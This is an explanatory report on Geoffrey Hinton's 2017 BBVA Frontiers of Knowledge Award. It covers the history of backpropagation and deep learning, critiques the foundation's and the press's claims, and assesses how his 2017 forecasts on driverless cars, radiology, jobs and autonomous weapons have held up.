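# The BBVA Foundation Frontiers of Knowledge Award to Geoffrey Hinton for deep learning

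## The research behind the award, 1986 to 2012

On 17 January 2017 the BBVA Foundation in Madrid, the philanthropic foundation of the Spanish bank BBVA, gave Geoffrey Hinton its Frontiers of Knowledge Award in Information and Communication Technologies for his work on machine learning, in which programs get better at a task by working through examples of it. Hinton, a British-born computer scientist, then split his time between the University of Toronto and Google. The award was part of the ninth edition, which the foundation dates 2016. Nearly all of his machine learning work concerned neural networks, and the results the foundation singles out date from between the mid-1980s and 2012.

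### Neural networks and symbolic AI

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that gives its strength. In the most common kind, as Hinton (1992) explained in *Scientific American*, a layer of input units holds the raw data (such as the brightness of each pixel), a layer of "hidden" units responds to the inputs, and a layer of output units gives the answer. The program usually starts with small random weights and adjusts them as it goes through the examples. Deep learning is machine learning with networks that have several layers between input and output.

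The rival approach was symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and the program reasons with them. The BBVA Foundation uses the example of a cat to illustrate the difficulty. Someone has to describe a cat to the machine, then how a real cat differs from a toy one, then how it differs from other medium-sized felines, and the list keeps growing.

That difficulty did not look fatal in 1972, when Hinton arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled that "AI" then meant symbolic AI, and that people saw neural networks as opposed to it. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on networks but had just given them up, partly because of a thesis by Terry Winograd, whose program could carry out typed commands to move coloured blocks. The other students argued that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved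 that networks were nonsense.

Minsky and Papert had proved something narrower in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of the late 1950s, had only one layer of adjustable weights. Its learning procedure would find a correct set of weights if one existed, but for some very simple tasks none exists. Suppose a unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ, and it should be on only when its two binary inputs are equal. It must be on for (0,0), so θ is below zero. It must be off for (1,0) and (0,1), so neither w₁ nor w₂ exceeds θ. Their sum is then at most 2θ, which is less than θ because θ is negative, so the unit stays off for (1,1), where it should be on.

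A hidden layer gets round this, but it was hard to train because the examples give the right output and not what the hidden units should do. Hinton thinks his opponents also wanted a guarantee of finding the best answer, and assumed that any method without one would get stuck in a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves although a much better one exists elsewhere. He calls this a myth that nobody bothered to test. He is telling the story as the man who won the argument, and the sceptics had some excuse. The Edinburgh computer had 64 kilobytes of memory for about 40 researchers, and one of his networks occupied it for hours.

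### Backpropagation, with numbers

Backpropagation works backwards from a network's error to find how each weight should change. The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a chain. The hidden and output units are linear, so each multiplies what it receives by a weight. The input is 1, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4, and the correct output is 1.

In the forward pass, the hidden unit's activity is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the output is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is below the target of 1. The error is usually measured as half the squared difference between the output and the target, which here is ½(0.2 − 1)² = 0.32.

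The backward pass starts at the output. The error changes with the output at a rate of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so raising the output lowers the error. The output is w₂ times 0.5, so the rate for w₂ (its gradient) is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. The hidden unit affects the output through w₂, which is 0.4, so the rate for the hidden unit's activity is −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32. Since the input is 1, the gradient for w₁ is also −0.32.

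The algorithm then moves each weight against its gradient, with a step size of 0.5. This gives w₁ = 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66 and w₂ = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The output rises to 0.396 and the error falls from 0.32 to about 0.18. The algorithm repeats these steps until the error is small enough.

Backpropagation requires no calculus beyond the chain rule taught in a first course. It is valuable because it saves computation. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network to measure the effect would take a million runs per step for a network with a million weights. The backward pass computes all the gradients at once, with roughly as much computation as one forward pass.

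Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave the method for layered networks of any depth. Their units have an S-shaped response, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs. That adds one factor, the slope of the curve, to the arithmetic above. For a connection from unit i up to unit j, the backward pass is:

∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

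∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ · yᵢ

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ · wⱼᵢ

The last line propagates the error backward by adding up what reaches unit i from every unit above it, and the calculation then repeats one layer down. They also added a fraction of the previous weight change to each new one, which sped up learning.

Their two demonstrations were tiny by later standards. In one, a network had to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, it found a neat solution that used only two hidden units. The other network learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, from triples such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". Given the first person and the relationship, it had to produce the second person. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 triples, and it got the remaining four right. Four test cases is not many,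 but what the hidden units had learned was more interesting. One separated English from Italian people, another coded for generation, and another for the branch of the family, although nothing in the input labelled any of these.

Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that their method could get stuck in local minima, though they rarely saw this happen except in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They also conceded that the method was not a plausible model of how brains learn, which must have disappointed Hinton in particular.

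### Who invented it

The BBVA Foundation describes backpropagation as "created by Hinton" on its page about him, but Hinton disagrees. In an April 2020 Reddit post, reported by Synced (2020), he wrote that he had seen press claims that he invented it, "and that is completely wrong". He added that this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had too much credit.

He was replying to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has argued for years about who invented backpropagation first. Schmidhuber bases his case, set out in *Who invented backpropagation?*, on the dates of earlier work. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient backward calculation, with computer code, in a 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, though he was studying rounding errors and did not mention neural networks. Stuart Dreyfus used it in 1973 to adjust the parameters of control systems. Paul Werbos briefly discussed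 its use for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis. The 1986 paper credits David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently, but does not cite Linnainmaa or Werbos.

Schmidhuber is right about the dates, but it is less clear how much follows from them. In *backstory of backpropagation*, Liu grants Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity" because the thesis was in Finnish and never published, and neural network research did not develop from it. According to Liu, Werbos had the method by 1971 but failed to get it into print until about 1982. Liu also points out that control theorists in the 1950s already had a technique that was a short step from backpropagation.

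The foundation is wrong to say that backpropagation was "created by" Hinton. He credits David Rumelhart with the basic idea, and earlier authors already had a way to compute gradients. In the University of Edinburgh interview, Hinton said he was "involved in introducing backpropagation" and in showing that it learned good representations for words, which is the family-tree result. That seems a fair description of what the 1986 paper added. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that hidden units trained this way come to represent useful things, and they published the result in *Nature*, where people would read it.

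### The unnamed algorithm of 1999

Backpropagation revived interest in neural networks but then fell short of expectations. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, published by Packt, Hinton said it was one of the overhyped ideas of the 1980s. Computers were slow, labelled examples were scarce, and networks with many layers were hard to train.

In its slides for the award, the BBVA Foundation dates the start of deep learning to an algorithm that Hinton developed in 1999, but does not name the algorithm. The best candidate is the training method that Hinton (1999) proposed in *Products of Experts* while he was running a neuroscience unit in London. This is an inference, based on the year and on the fact that Hinton's deep networks of 2006 build directly on the method. The method is now usually called contrastive divergence, a name that does not appear in the 1999 paper. Hinton (2000)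 used the name in the title of a technical report, *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, and Hinton (2002) kept that title for the journal article.

A product of experts combines many simple models of the same data, called experts, by multiplying their probabilities, so a very low probability from any one of them can rule out a candidate. For sentences, one expert might check that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. The important special case is the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer of visible units (the pixels, for an image), one layer of hidden units, and no connections within a layer. Each hidden unit acts as one expert. The network is trained without labels to give high probability to data like its training examples.

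To train such a model exactly, one compares the real data with data that the model generates when left to run for a very long time. That takes far too long, and the samples are noisy. Hinton's shortcut was to run it for a single step. Put a real image on the visible units and switch the hidden units on or off at random, with the probabilities that the weights dictate. Use those hidden units to reconstruct the image, and update the hidden units once more from the reconstruction. Then change each weight by

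Δwᵢⱼ = ε ( ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩reconstruction )

where ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ is how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together and ε is a small step size. If the two are on together more often with real images than with reconstructions, the weight between them goes up. If it's the other way round, it goes down. When the model no longer distorts the data, the two terms cancel and learning stops.

In 1999 Hinton admitted that he had no single convincing argument for why one step should be enough. He offered instead "a product of four less convincing arguments", the first being that it worked in simulations. By 2002 he had better evidence. He computed the exact quantities for 100,000 small random networks and found that an update almost always improved the measure it was meant to improve. The probability of the training data, which matters most, fell in two of 1,000 networks.

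The 2002 article also contains the step that leads to deep learning. To recognise handwritten digits, Hinton trained one hidden layer on the images, then a second on the activities of the first, as if those activities were the data. The error rate was 1.1%, compared with 5.1% for a simple method that copies the label of the most similar training image. He warned that his figure was too favourable because he had chosen the network design by its score on the test images.

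In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh presented a general method for training a deep network one layer at a time. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on the data, froze its weights, and used its hidden activities as the data for training the next machine. They could repeat this for any number of layers before fine-tuning the whole stack together. They proved that adding a layer this way improves the model if the layers are equal in size and learning is exact, but their practical networks did not meet these conditions.

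They tested the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. It had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, and it misclassified 1.25% of the images. The best general-purpose backpropagation networks had an error rate of 1.5%, and support vector machines, a popular alternative at the time, had 1.4%. These margins are small, and networks with built-in knowledge of image geometry already did better. The result mattered because it showed that a deep network could be trained well, when most people had stopped expecting that.

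Layer-by-layer training gave backpropagation a good starting point, but within a few years researchers found easier alternatives: more careful random starting weights, units whose response does not flatten out for large inputs, graphics processors, and much more labelled data. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group reached 0.35% error on MNIST with plain backpropagation on a graphics processor, using distorted copies of the training digits as extra data. Pre-training on unlabelled data returned later with large language models, but those train all their layers at once with backpropagation.

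### Phone recognition, 2009

Layer-by-layer training produced the first of the two practical successes the foundation cites. Speech recognisers of the time used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, along with a statistical model of how each state sounds. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton replaced the sound model with a deep network and left the rest of the system largely unchanged.

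The researchers used TIMIT, a standard corpus of recorded American English, with 462 speakers for training, 50 for tuning and 24 for the final test. The network received 11 successive frames of sound, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the one before. It classified the middle frame into one of 183 classes (61 speech sounds, or phones, with three states each). A standard decoder then turned these frame-by-frame predictions into a sequence of phones. The researchers trained the layers one at a time by contrastive divergence, without labels, and then fine-tuned the network with backpropagation.

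The best version had four layers of 2,048 hidden units and a narrower layer of 128 on top. Its phone error rate was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best previous result on the same test and 26.1% for an older kind of neural network. Mohamed and colleagues chose the 23.0% as the lowest of several scores on the test speakers, so it slightly overstates the model's accuracy. But the other deep versions in their tables also had error rates under 24%, so the improvement doesn't depend on that choice.

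The network's 2009 result lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points, eliminating about 6% of the errors. The BBVA Foundation writes that the network "improved substantially" on thirty years' work. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that his students' networks were "only slightly better", which describes the 2009 result more accurately.

The foundation's wording better fits the work that followed. Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues (2010), in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, reduced the TIMIT error to 20.5%. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) then applied the approach to real voice searches on Microsoft's Bing, which involved spontaneous speech and a large vocabulary, and cut sentence errors by 16.0% and 23.2% relative to two versions of the older system. This was the more important test because many methods do well only on TIMIT. In a joint 2012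 article by Hinton, Deng and colleagues, four research groups reported that deep networks beat the older sound models on a variety of benchmarks, sometimes by a large margin. By then Google had also put a deep network into Android phones.

### ImageNet, 2012

The other success was in recognising objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). ImageNet is a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. Its yearly competition used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training and 150,000 more for testing. A program could make five guesses per picture, and the main score was how often all five were wrong.

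The network had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, in five convolutional layers and three ordinary ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. Krizhevsky trained the network with backpropagation on two graphics cards for five to six days. The team used two methods to stop it from memorising the training pictures. They fed it shifted and mirrored copies, and they randomly switched off half the units in two of the upper layers at each step, a technique called dropout. They skipped layer-by-layer training for simplicity, although they still expected it to help.

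Their competition entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that this was "the way the dam broke", and large numbers of researchers switched to neural networks.

The BBVA Foundation writes that a network of 650,000 "neurons", trained with 1.2 million images, reduced the error rate "by almost half". This loosely describes the competition result, a 42% cut from the runner-up's 26.2% to 15.3%. However, the 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much bigger set of ImageNet pictures. A single network trained on the 1.2 million images, which is what the foundation describes, had an error of 18.2% on the competition's validation images, about 31% below the runner-up's. On the 2010 competition's test set, a single network had an error of 17.0%, about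 a third below the best published result of 25.7%.

The foundation also compares this to a machine that learns to identify a cat without anyone having described one to it. That is accurate, and it is the real contrast with symbolic AI, but it leaves out that people had first sorted all 1.2 million training pictures into categories.

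## The jury's decision and the press coverage, January 2017

The BBVA Foundation promotes research, explains science to the public, and gives prizes in the sciences and the arts. It set up the Frontiers of Knowledge Awards in 2008. The ceremony for the eighteenth edition took place in June 2026, according to Europa Press' *Premios Fundación BBVA Fronteras del Conocimiento celebran el poder transformador y unificador* (2026). The ninth edition had eight categories, from basic sciences and biomedicine to climate change and contemporary music. The BBVA Foundation (2017) put the total prize money at 3.2 million euros, split equally, or 400,000 euros per category. Hinton was the only winner in his category and collected the award in Madrid on 15 June 2017.

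The foundation gives the 400,000-euro award for existing results, whereas a research grant funds proposed work. The foundation's stated aim is to recognise completed research and make the people behind it more visible.

The foundation also funded 15 applied research projects on environmental, biomedical and AI problems in December 2026 through its "Prismas y Problemas" programme, according to Europa Press' *Fundación BBVA impulsa 15 proyectos de investigación aplicada* (2026). The stated subject is AI in general, which could cover almost anything, so the announcement is no evidence that any of the money goes to safety research. A month earlier, the foundation had given its separate computing prizes to nine scientists and one company. Nova Ciencia's *La Fundación BBVA distingue a nueve científicos y una empresa* (2026) describes their work, without mentioning safety, as already in use in fields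 such as robotics, biometrics and devices for the care of older people.

### How the jury chose

Institutions around the world nominate candidates for the Frontiers awards. A committee from the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), the country's main public research body, ranks the candidates and sends a shortlist, with its reasons, to an international jury, which picks the winner. CSIC appoints the chair of each jury. The foundation says the juries work in complete independence, though it chooses the other members jointly with CSIC.

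Ana Guerrero of CSIC coordinated the committee for Hinton's category. Its other members were Gonzalo Álvarez (physical and information technologies), Carmen García (particle physics), Jesús Marco de Lucas (physics), Pedro Meseguer (AI) and Federico Thomas Arroyo (robotics). Meseguer worked at CSIC's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, whose director was the jury's secretary. The committee and jury stages were therefore not entirely separate, though this is understandable in a country with one large research council. In its announcement, the BBVA Foundation (2017) did not disclose who had nominated Hinton or who else was shortlisted.

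The jury had seven members. The BBVA Foundation's catalogue of the ninth edition, *Premios Fundación BBVA Fronteras del Conocimiento* (2017), lists their fields.

| Juror | Institution | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Georg Gottlob (chair) | University of Oxford and TU Wien | Algorithms, database theory, AI, web data |
| Ramón López de Mántaras (secretary) | CSIC | AI |
| Regina Barzilay | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Computational linguistics |
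| Liz Burd | University of Newcastle, Australia | Computer science and its teaching |
| Oussama Khatib | Stanford University | Robotics |
| Rudolf Kruse | University of Magdeburg | Statistics, expert systems, neural networks, fuzzy systems |
| Joos Vandewalle | KU Leuven | System theory, signal processing, neural networks |

Only Kruse and Vandewalle have neural networks among their listed fields. The other jurors worked in related fields, some of them in areas of AI where researchers had long ignored neural networks.

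### The citation

The jury's full minutes do not appear to be public. The longest published excerpt is five paragraphs in the catalogue, and the foundation's press releases quote shorter pieces of the same text.

The jury gave the award to Hinton "for his pioneering and highly influential work on machine learning" and called him the world's most important figure in neural networks. It credited him with developing backpropagation "in collaboration with the late David Rumelhart", and with the 1999 algorithm that became "the major building block" of deep learning. The jury explained that deep networks learn their own representations of the data, so nobody has to design the features by hand. It ended by describing the effect of this work on speech recognition, image recognition and language processing.

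Most of this is accurate. The description of the 1999 algorithm as a "building block" fits the deep networks of 2006 and the phone recogniser of 2009 better than the 2012 image network, which did not use it. By 2017 the algorithm was mostly of historical interest.

The jury also made two claims of priority. One is that Hinton was the first to emphasise a "differentiable training criterion" for neural networks, a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights, so that a program can calculate which way to move each one. This claim is hard to refute because "emphasise" is vague, but if the jury meant that Hinton was the first to use such a criterion, it was wrong. Backpropagation requires one, and Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) dates the first application of efficient backpropagation to neural networks to a 1981 paper by Paul Werbos.

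The jury's other claim is that Hinton was the first to use backpropagation through time to learn sequences. This technique treats each time step of a network as another layer, then runs the ordinary backward pass through all of them. The earliest extension to sequences that Schmidhuber lists dates from 1987, after the paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. Schmidhuber has no wish to flatter Hinton, and his list is compatible with the jury's claim, but it does not prove that nobody did so earlier.

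López de Mántaras and Barzilay also commented for the press release, saying that Hinton had set off a "revolution" that had "astounded" even AI researchers, who had not expected such fast progress. The foundation quotes only those two words from them directly.

Hinton won alone, although the rules allow any number of people to share the prize for joint or parallel work. In the same edition, three biologists shared the biomedicine award for the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The jury named Rumelhart, who had died, but not Ronald Williams, the third author of the 1986 paper. Hinton gave others more credit at the ceremony in June, when he told the audience that the moral of his career was "get yourself some very good graduate students."

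### Learning "in the same way as the human brain"

In the headline of its release, the foundation's press office credited Hinton with the first machines able to learn "in the same way as the human brain". The jury had written only that his work "is inspired by" how the brain works.

The comparison has some basis, since brains and neural networks both spread the work over many connected units and learn from experience by changing the strengths of the connections. But Rosenblatt's perceptron, which also learned by adjusting its weights, resembled a brain in that loose sense before Hinton's machines did. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had simulated it on an IBM 704 by 1957, according to *Leaf diseases detection using deep learning methods* (2025). Its promoters also made very similar claims for it. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) attributes the later collapse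 of interest partly to scientists and journalists who had "dramatically oversold" the perceptron and promised "thinking machines".

In any stricter sense, "the same way" is wrong. Hinton and his co-authors had already acknowledged in their 1986 paper that backpropagation was not a plausible model of learning in brains. An interview with Hinton on the blog of the investment firm Radical Ventures includes the remark that backpropagation is "most likely not the way our brain processes information". Even in the release, Hinton is more cautious than the headline. He talks of computing "in a way similar to the human brain" and adds that "we still have lots to learn about how the brain actually works".

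The BBVA Foundation's profile of Hinton is also inaccurate about how the networks learn. The foundation writes that when a network recognises a test image, the connections that led to the right answer become stronger. This resembles the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 idea that pathways in the brain grow stronger each time they are used. Backpropagation instead adjusts each weight up or down, whichever reduces the error. If the output in the earlier worked example had been exactly right, no weight would have changed.

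Translation may have played a part in this. In the English release, Hinton explains that the brain "learns by changing the strengths of connections". In the Spanish one, the BBVA Foundation's *La Fundación BBVA premia al artífice de las primeras máquinas* (2017), he says the brain learns "al reforzar las conexiones", by strengthening the connections, which omits that connections can also weaken.

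The history in the release is similarly muddled. The foundation writes that results in the mid-2000s drew scientists back to neural networks because Hinton had created an algorithm that let a computer learn from its mistakes. The date is about right. *Predictive accuracy of recommender algorithms* (2024) also has enthusiasm returning after the 2006 paper by Hinton, Osindero and Teh. But the new part of that paper was a way to train each layer without labels, and without right answers there are no mistakes to learn from. The algorithm that learns from mistakes is backpropagation, which was 20 years old by then.

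In 2009, Hinton's programs made a modest gain on one speech test, but the foundation claims that from that year they "were soon beating every record in the AI area".

### Credit for backpropagation, Siri and driverless cars

The BBVA Foundation gave Hinton more credit for backpropagation in its less formal texts. The jury said he developed it with Rumelhart. In its slides, the BBVA Foundation (2017) said he developed it in the mid-1980s and did not mention Rumelhart, and in the profile it described the method as "created by Hinton".

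The jury's version is the best of these, although it leaves out the earlier inventors, whom Hinton acknowledged when he spoke to Ford. The foundation has since added the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton's online profile, which still includes the words "created by Hinton".

The foundation announced that Hinton's contributions "have enabled" driverless cars and personal assistants like Siri, along with machine translation and image recognition. The jury mentioned only speech, images and language, where the link to Hinton's research is direct, and left out Siri and cars.

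The press release's word "enabled" is too strong, because voice assistants and driverless cars both existed before deep networks came to dominate speech and image recognition. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, a year before the ImageNet result, and several driverless cars finished a desert race held by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. Deep learning improved speech recognition in the assistants and image recognition in the cars, though driving requires much more than recognising images. In its own slides, the foundation more accurately credited Hinton's work with greatly improving the results of machine learning in areas such as assistants and "image recognition for driverless vehicles" (in translation).

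### Press coverage

The announcement spread widely, but mostly in the foundation's own words. On 17 January the foundation published the press release in Spanish and English, distributed it through PR Newswire, and offered broadcasters a video of Hinton's first interview after hearing the news.

The bank BBVA published a shortened version of the release on its website the same day. Nearly all the text of BBVA (2017) comes from the release, apart from a new introduction and a misspelling of Hinton as "Hilton". The new parts made larger claims than the release. According to the introduction, Hinton had been "instrumental" at Google in developing driverless systems and software to classify tumours. The foundation had linked his research to both but had not claimed that he worked on either at Google. According to a subheading, self-driving family cars would arrive in five years, although Hinton's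 bet in the text below it was five to ten. A second piece, BBVA's *Geoff Hinton* (2017), followed on 30 January. It drew on the foundation's interview and opened with his worry about autonomous weapons.

The other substantial article came from Hinton's employer, the University of Toronto. *U of T computer scientist takes international prize for groundbreaking work* ends with the line "Condensed from BBVA release". Its main addition was that Stephen Cook, also of Toronto, had won the same award the year before. The university dropped the headline about the human brain and softened one of Hinton's quotations about how a computer would learn, changing "like the brain does" to "in a way similar to the brain".

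The university kept the credit for Siri and driverless cars, though, and stated it as fact without attribution. Readers who saw the claim on both sites might have taken the university for a second source, but the claim came from the same press release.

Searches for independent coverage in *El País* and *La Vanguardia*, from the news agencies EFE and Europa Press, and from the Spanish science news service SINC turn up no article about the award from January 2017. This is weak evidence that none existed, because old agency copy often disappears from the web and other papers, such as *El Mundo* and *ABC*, may have carried the story. The Spanish release also gives dates for press conferences to announce the remaining winners, so reporters probably attended one for Hinton.

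None of the surviving coverage quotes a scientist outside the jury or discusses who else deserved credit. Reporters could have called Schmidhuber, whose survey listing many earlier inventors had come out less than three years before.

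## What Hinton said in 2017 and how it has held up

The foundation's press release of January 2017 also carried Hinton's forecasts. Almost ten years later, most of them can be compared with what happened.

### Two interviews and a speech

Hinton made the forecasts in two interviews with the foundation. He gave the first on film in January 2017, after hearing that he had won. The press release of 17 January and the bank's article of 30 January both seem to draw on it, since they share a long quotation about the brain that the BBVA Foundation's *The Nobel Prize in Physics has gone to Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) traces to that occasion. The second is a short, undated interview on his profile page.

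In the profile interview, Hinton told the BBVA Foundation that machines would probably get smarter than people "in almost everything", but that it would take a long time. Pressed for a time scale, he would only say more than five years, because beyond that "it's safer not to make predictions". He gave the same five-year limit for predictions in *Four Questions For* (2017), a question-and-answer piece from that January. He explained that ten years earlier, most AI researchers would have been very confident that a neural network could not learn to translate from raw text alone, but by 2017 that method worked best.

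The rule is sensible, but he broke it in the other interview. His prediction about cars was for five to ten years ahead, entirely beyond the period he thought was safe to predict.

The third occasion was the award ceremony in Madrid on 15 June. In the extracts that the BBVA Foundation published, Hinton described a battle of more than fifty years between symbolic AI, which relied on facts and rules entered by hand, and neural networks, which learn from experience. He said most people in AI had thought the networks "a ridiculous fantasy", and he credited his students with the speech and image systems that changed that view.

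Hinton was telling this history from the winning side, but he worded his claim with some care, saying that neural networks had become the accepted way to solve "many of the problems" that had defeated classical AI. He was less gracious in a 2025 episode of the podcast One Decision, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, where he said of the believers in symbolic rules that their "day is over but they're not going away peacefully".

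### Cars

In the BBVA Foundation release, Hinton bet that people shopping for a family car five to ten years later would be buying "an autonomous model". That period began in January 2022 and ends in January 2027. With a month left, he has lost the bet, because the ordinary new family car still needs a driver.

On a more generous reading, any car that a private buyer can get and that drives itself some of the time would count. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz won approval in Nevada and California for a system that lets the driver look away in slow traffic on certain freeways, though the driver must take over when asked. Tesla's far more widely used system steers through city streets, but in 2024 the company added "Supervised" to the system's name because the driver had to keep watching the road. Most people would not consider a car with either system an autonomous family car.

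Driverless taxis did arrive. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). A taxi company can pick its cities, map them in detail, keep its cars off the road in bad conditions and have staff on call when one gets stuck, whereas someone who buys a family car expects it to go anywhere.

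His separate claim about safety has held up much better. In the interview that BBVA reported, he said driverless cars would be "much, much safer than current vehicles". *Fortune* reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and it covers only the places where Waymo chose to drive. It also covers too few miles to show much about deaths, since American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance. But only a very large bias could account for all of the 82% difference.

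Driverless cars have done less well on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

### Reading scans

Hinton said in the same BBVA article that computers would "pretty soon" be better than radiologists at reading CAT scans, MRI scans and x-rays. He had some grounds for this. In *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* (2017), a lecture in Toronto that March, he described a network that graded diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina about as well as most doctors, though the very best were still slightly better. He had gone further in late 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would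 outperform them within five years.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening supported by software. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and most low-risk images then went to a single radiologist. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In the follow-up, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

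These results are impressive, but a radiologist still read every scan. The trial shows that radiologists do better with software than without it, which is a different claim from Hinton's. Mammograms are also unusually uniform images. *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025) found that on a deliberately hard set of 50 mixed cases, specialists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 30%. Such results date quickly, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model, is already several generations old.

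Radiologists are in demand. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa (2025) reports a record 1,208 American training places in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and average pay of $520,000, 48% above its 2015 level.

In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times*, for Steve Lohr's article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to a weaker source, an AI-written profile published alongside the *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* transcript, he has also attributed his mistake in recent interviews to not fully understanding what else radiologists do and overlooking how much more health care people will use when it gets cheaper.

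His prediction to the foundation was narrower than the 2016 forecast because it covered who would read scans better but not who would have a job. He was about right on some narrow tasks, but "pretty soon" was too early for the whole range of scans he listed.

### Unemployment and unequal wealth

In January 2017 Hinton was not very worried about unemployment. According to BBVA, he saw the problem as a society where the extra wealth from better technology "isn't shared evenly".

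He still says this, but he now expects the job losses too. In a December 2024 interview with the Nobel Prize organisation (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024), he put the replacement of "lots of jobs" first among the short-term risks. On the One Decision podcast he gave the example of his niece, who answers letters for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes but took five with a chatbot drafting it, so the service would need a fifth as many people to answer the same number. He argued that if doctors became five times as efficient, patients would happily use five times as much care, but that people want only so much of many other things. He thought a universal basic income would be necessary to stop people starving but would do nothing for their dignity.

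The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which kinds of work are like medicine and which are like letters. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

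Overall employment has so far fit Hinton's calm view in 2017 better than his worried one in 2025, although young workers may be an early exception. None of these studies tests his main claim, which was about who gets the money. Nearly all the gains could go to the owners of the machines even if everyone stayed in work.

### Autonomous weapons

Hinton's strongest language in 2017 was about weapons. He told the BBVA Foundation that "squadrons of killer drones" were "a present danger", and in the BBVA article he imagined someone like Hitler in charge of big fleets of them. He wanted a new Geneva Convention, like the treaties that protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians in war.

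Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons ever since. A group of government experts first met in Geneva in November 2017, under the UN convention that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks. The group's mandate ended in 2026, ahead of a review conference that November.

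No such treaty is in force at the end of 2026. Even if countries decided to start formal negotiations, they would still have to draft and ratify the treaty, and ratification alone usually takes years.

The main difficulty is verification, because a drone that a person steers and a drone that picks its own targets can be the same machine with different software, and an inspector can't tell them apart by looking. Hinton told One Decision something similar about AI in general, that nobody could check what other countries were developing without access to all their servers, which they would never grant. He did not apply this to his proposal for weapons, but it is an objection to that proposal too. A treaty could still make some weapons shameful to use, as the bans on chemical weapons did, even if it didn't catch every violation.

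### Machines taking over

Hinton told the BBVA Foundation in January 2017 that "we are very far away" from machines turning against people. Hinton, then 69, said in *Four Questions For* that he would "probably not" live to see agents with human-level perception, language, reasoning and motor control, though he would not rule it out.

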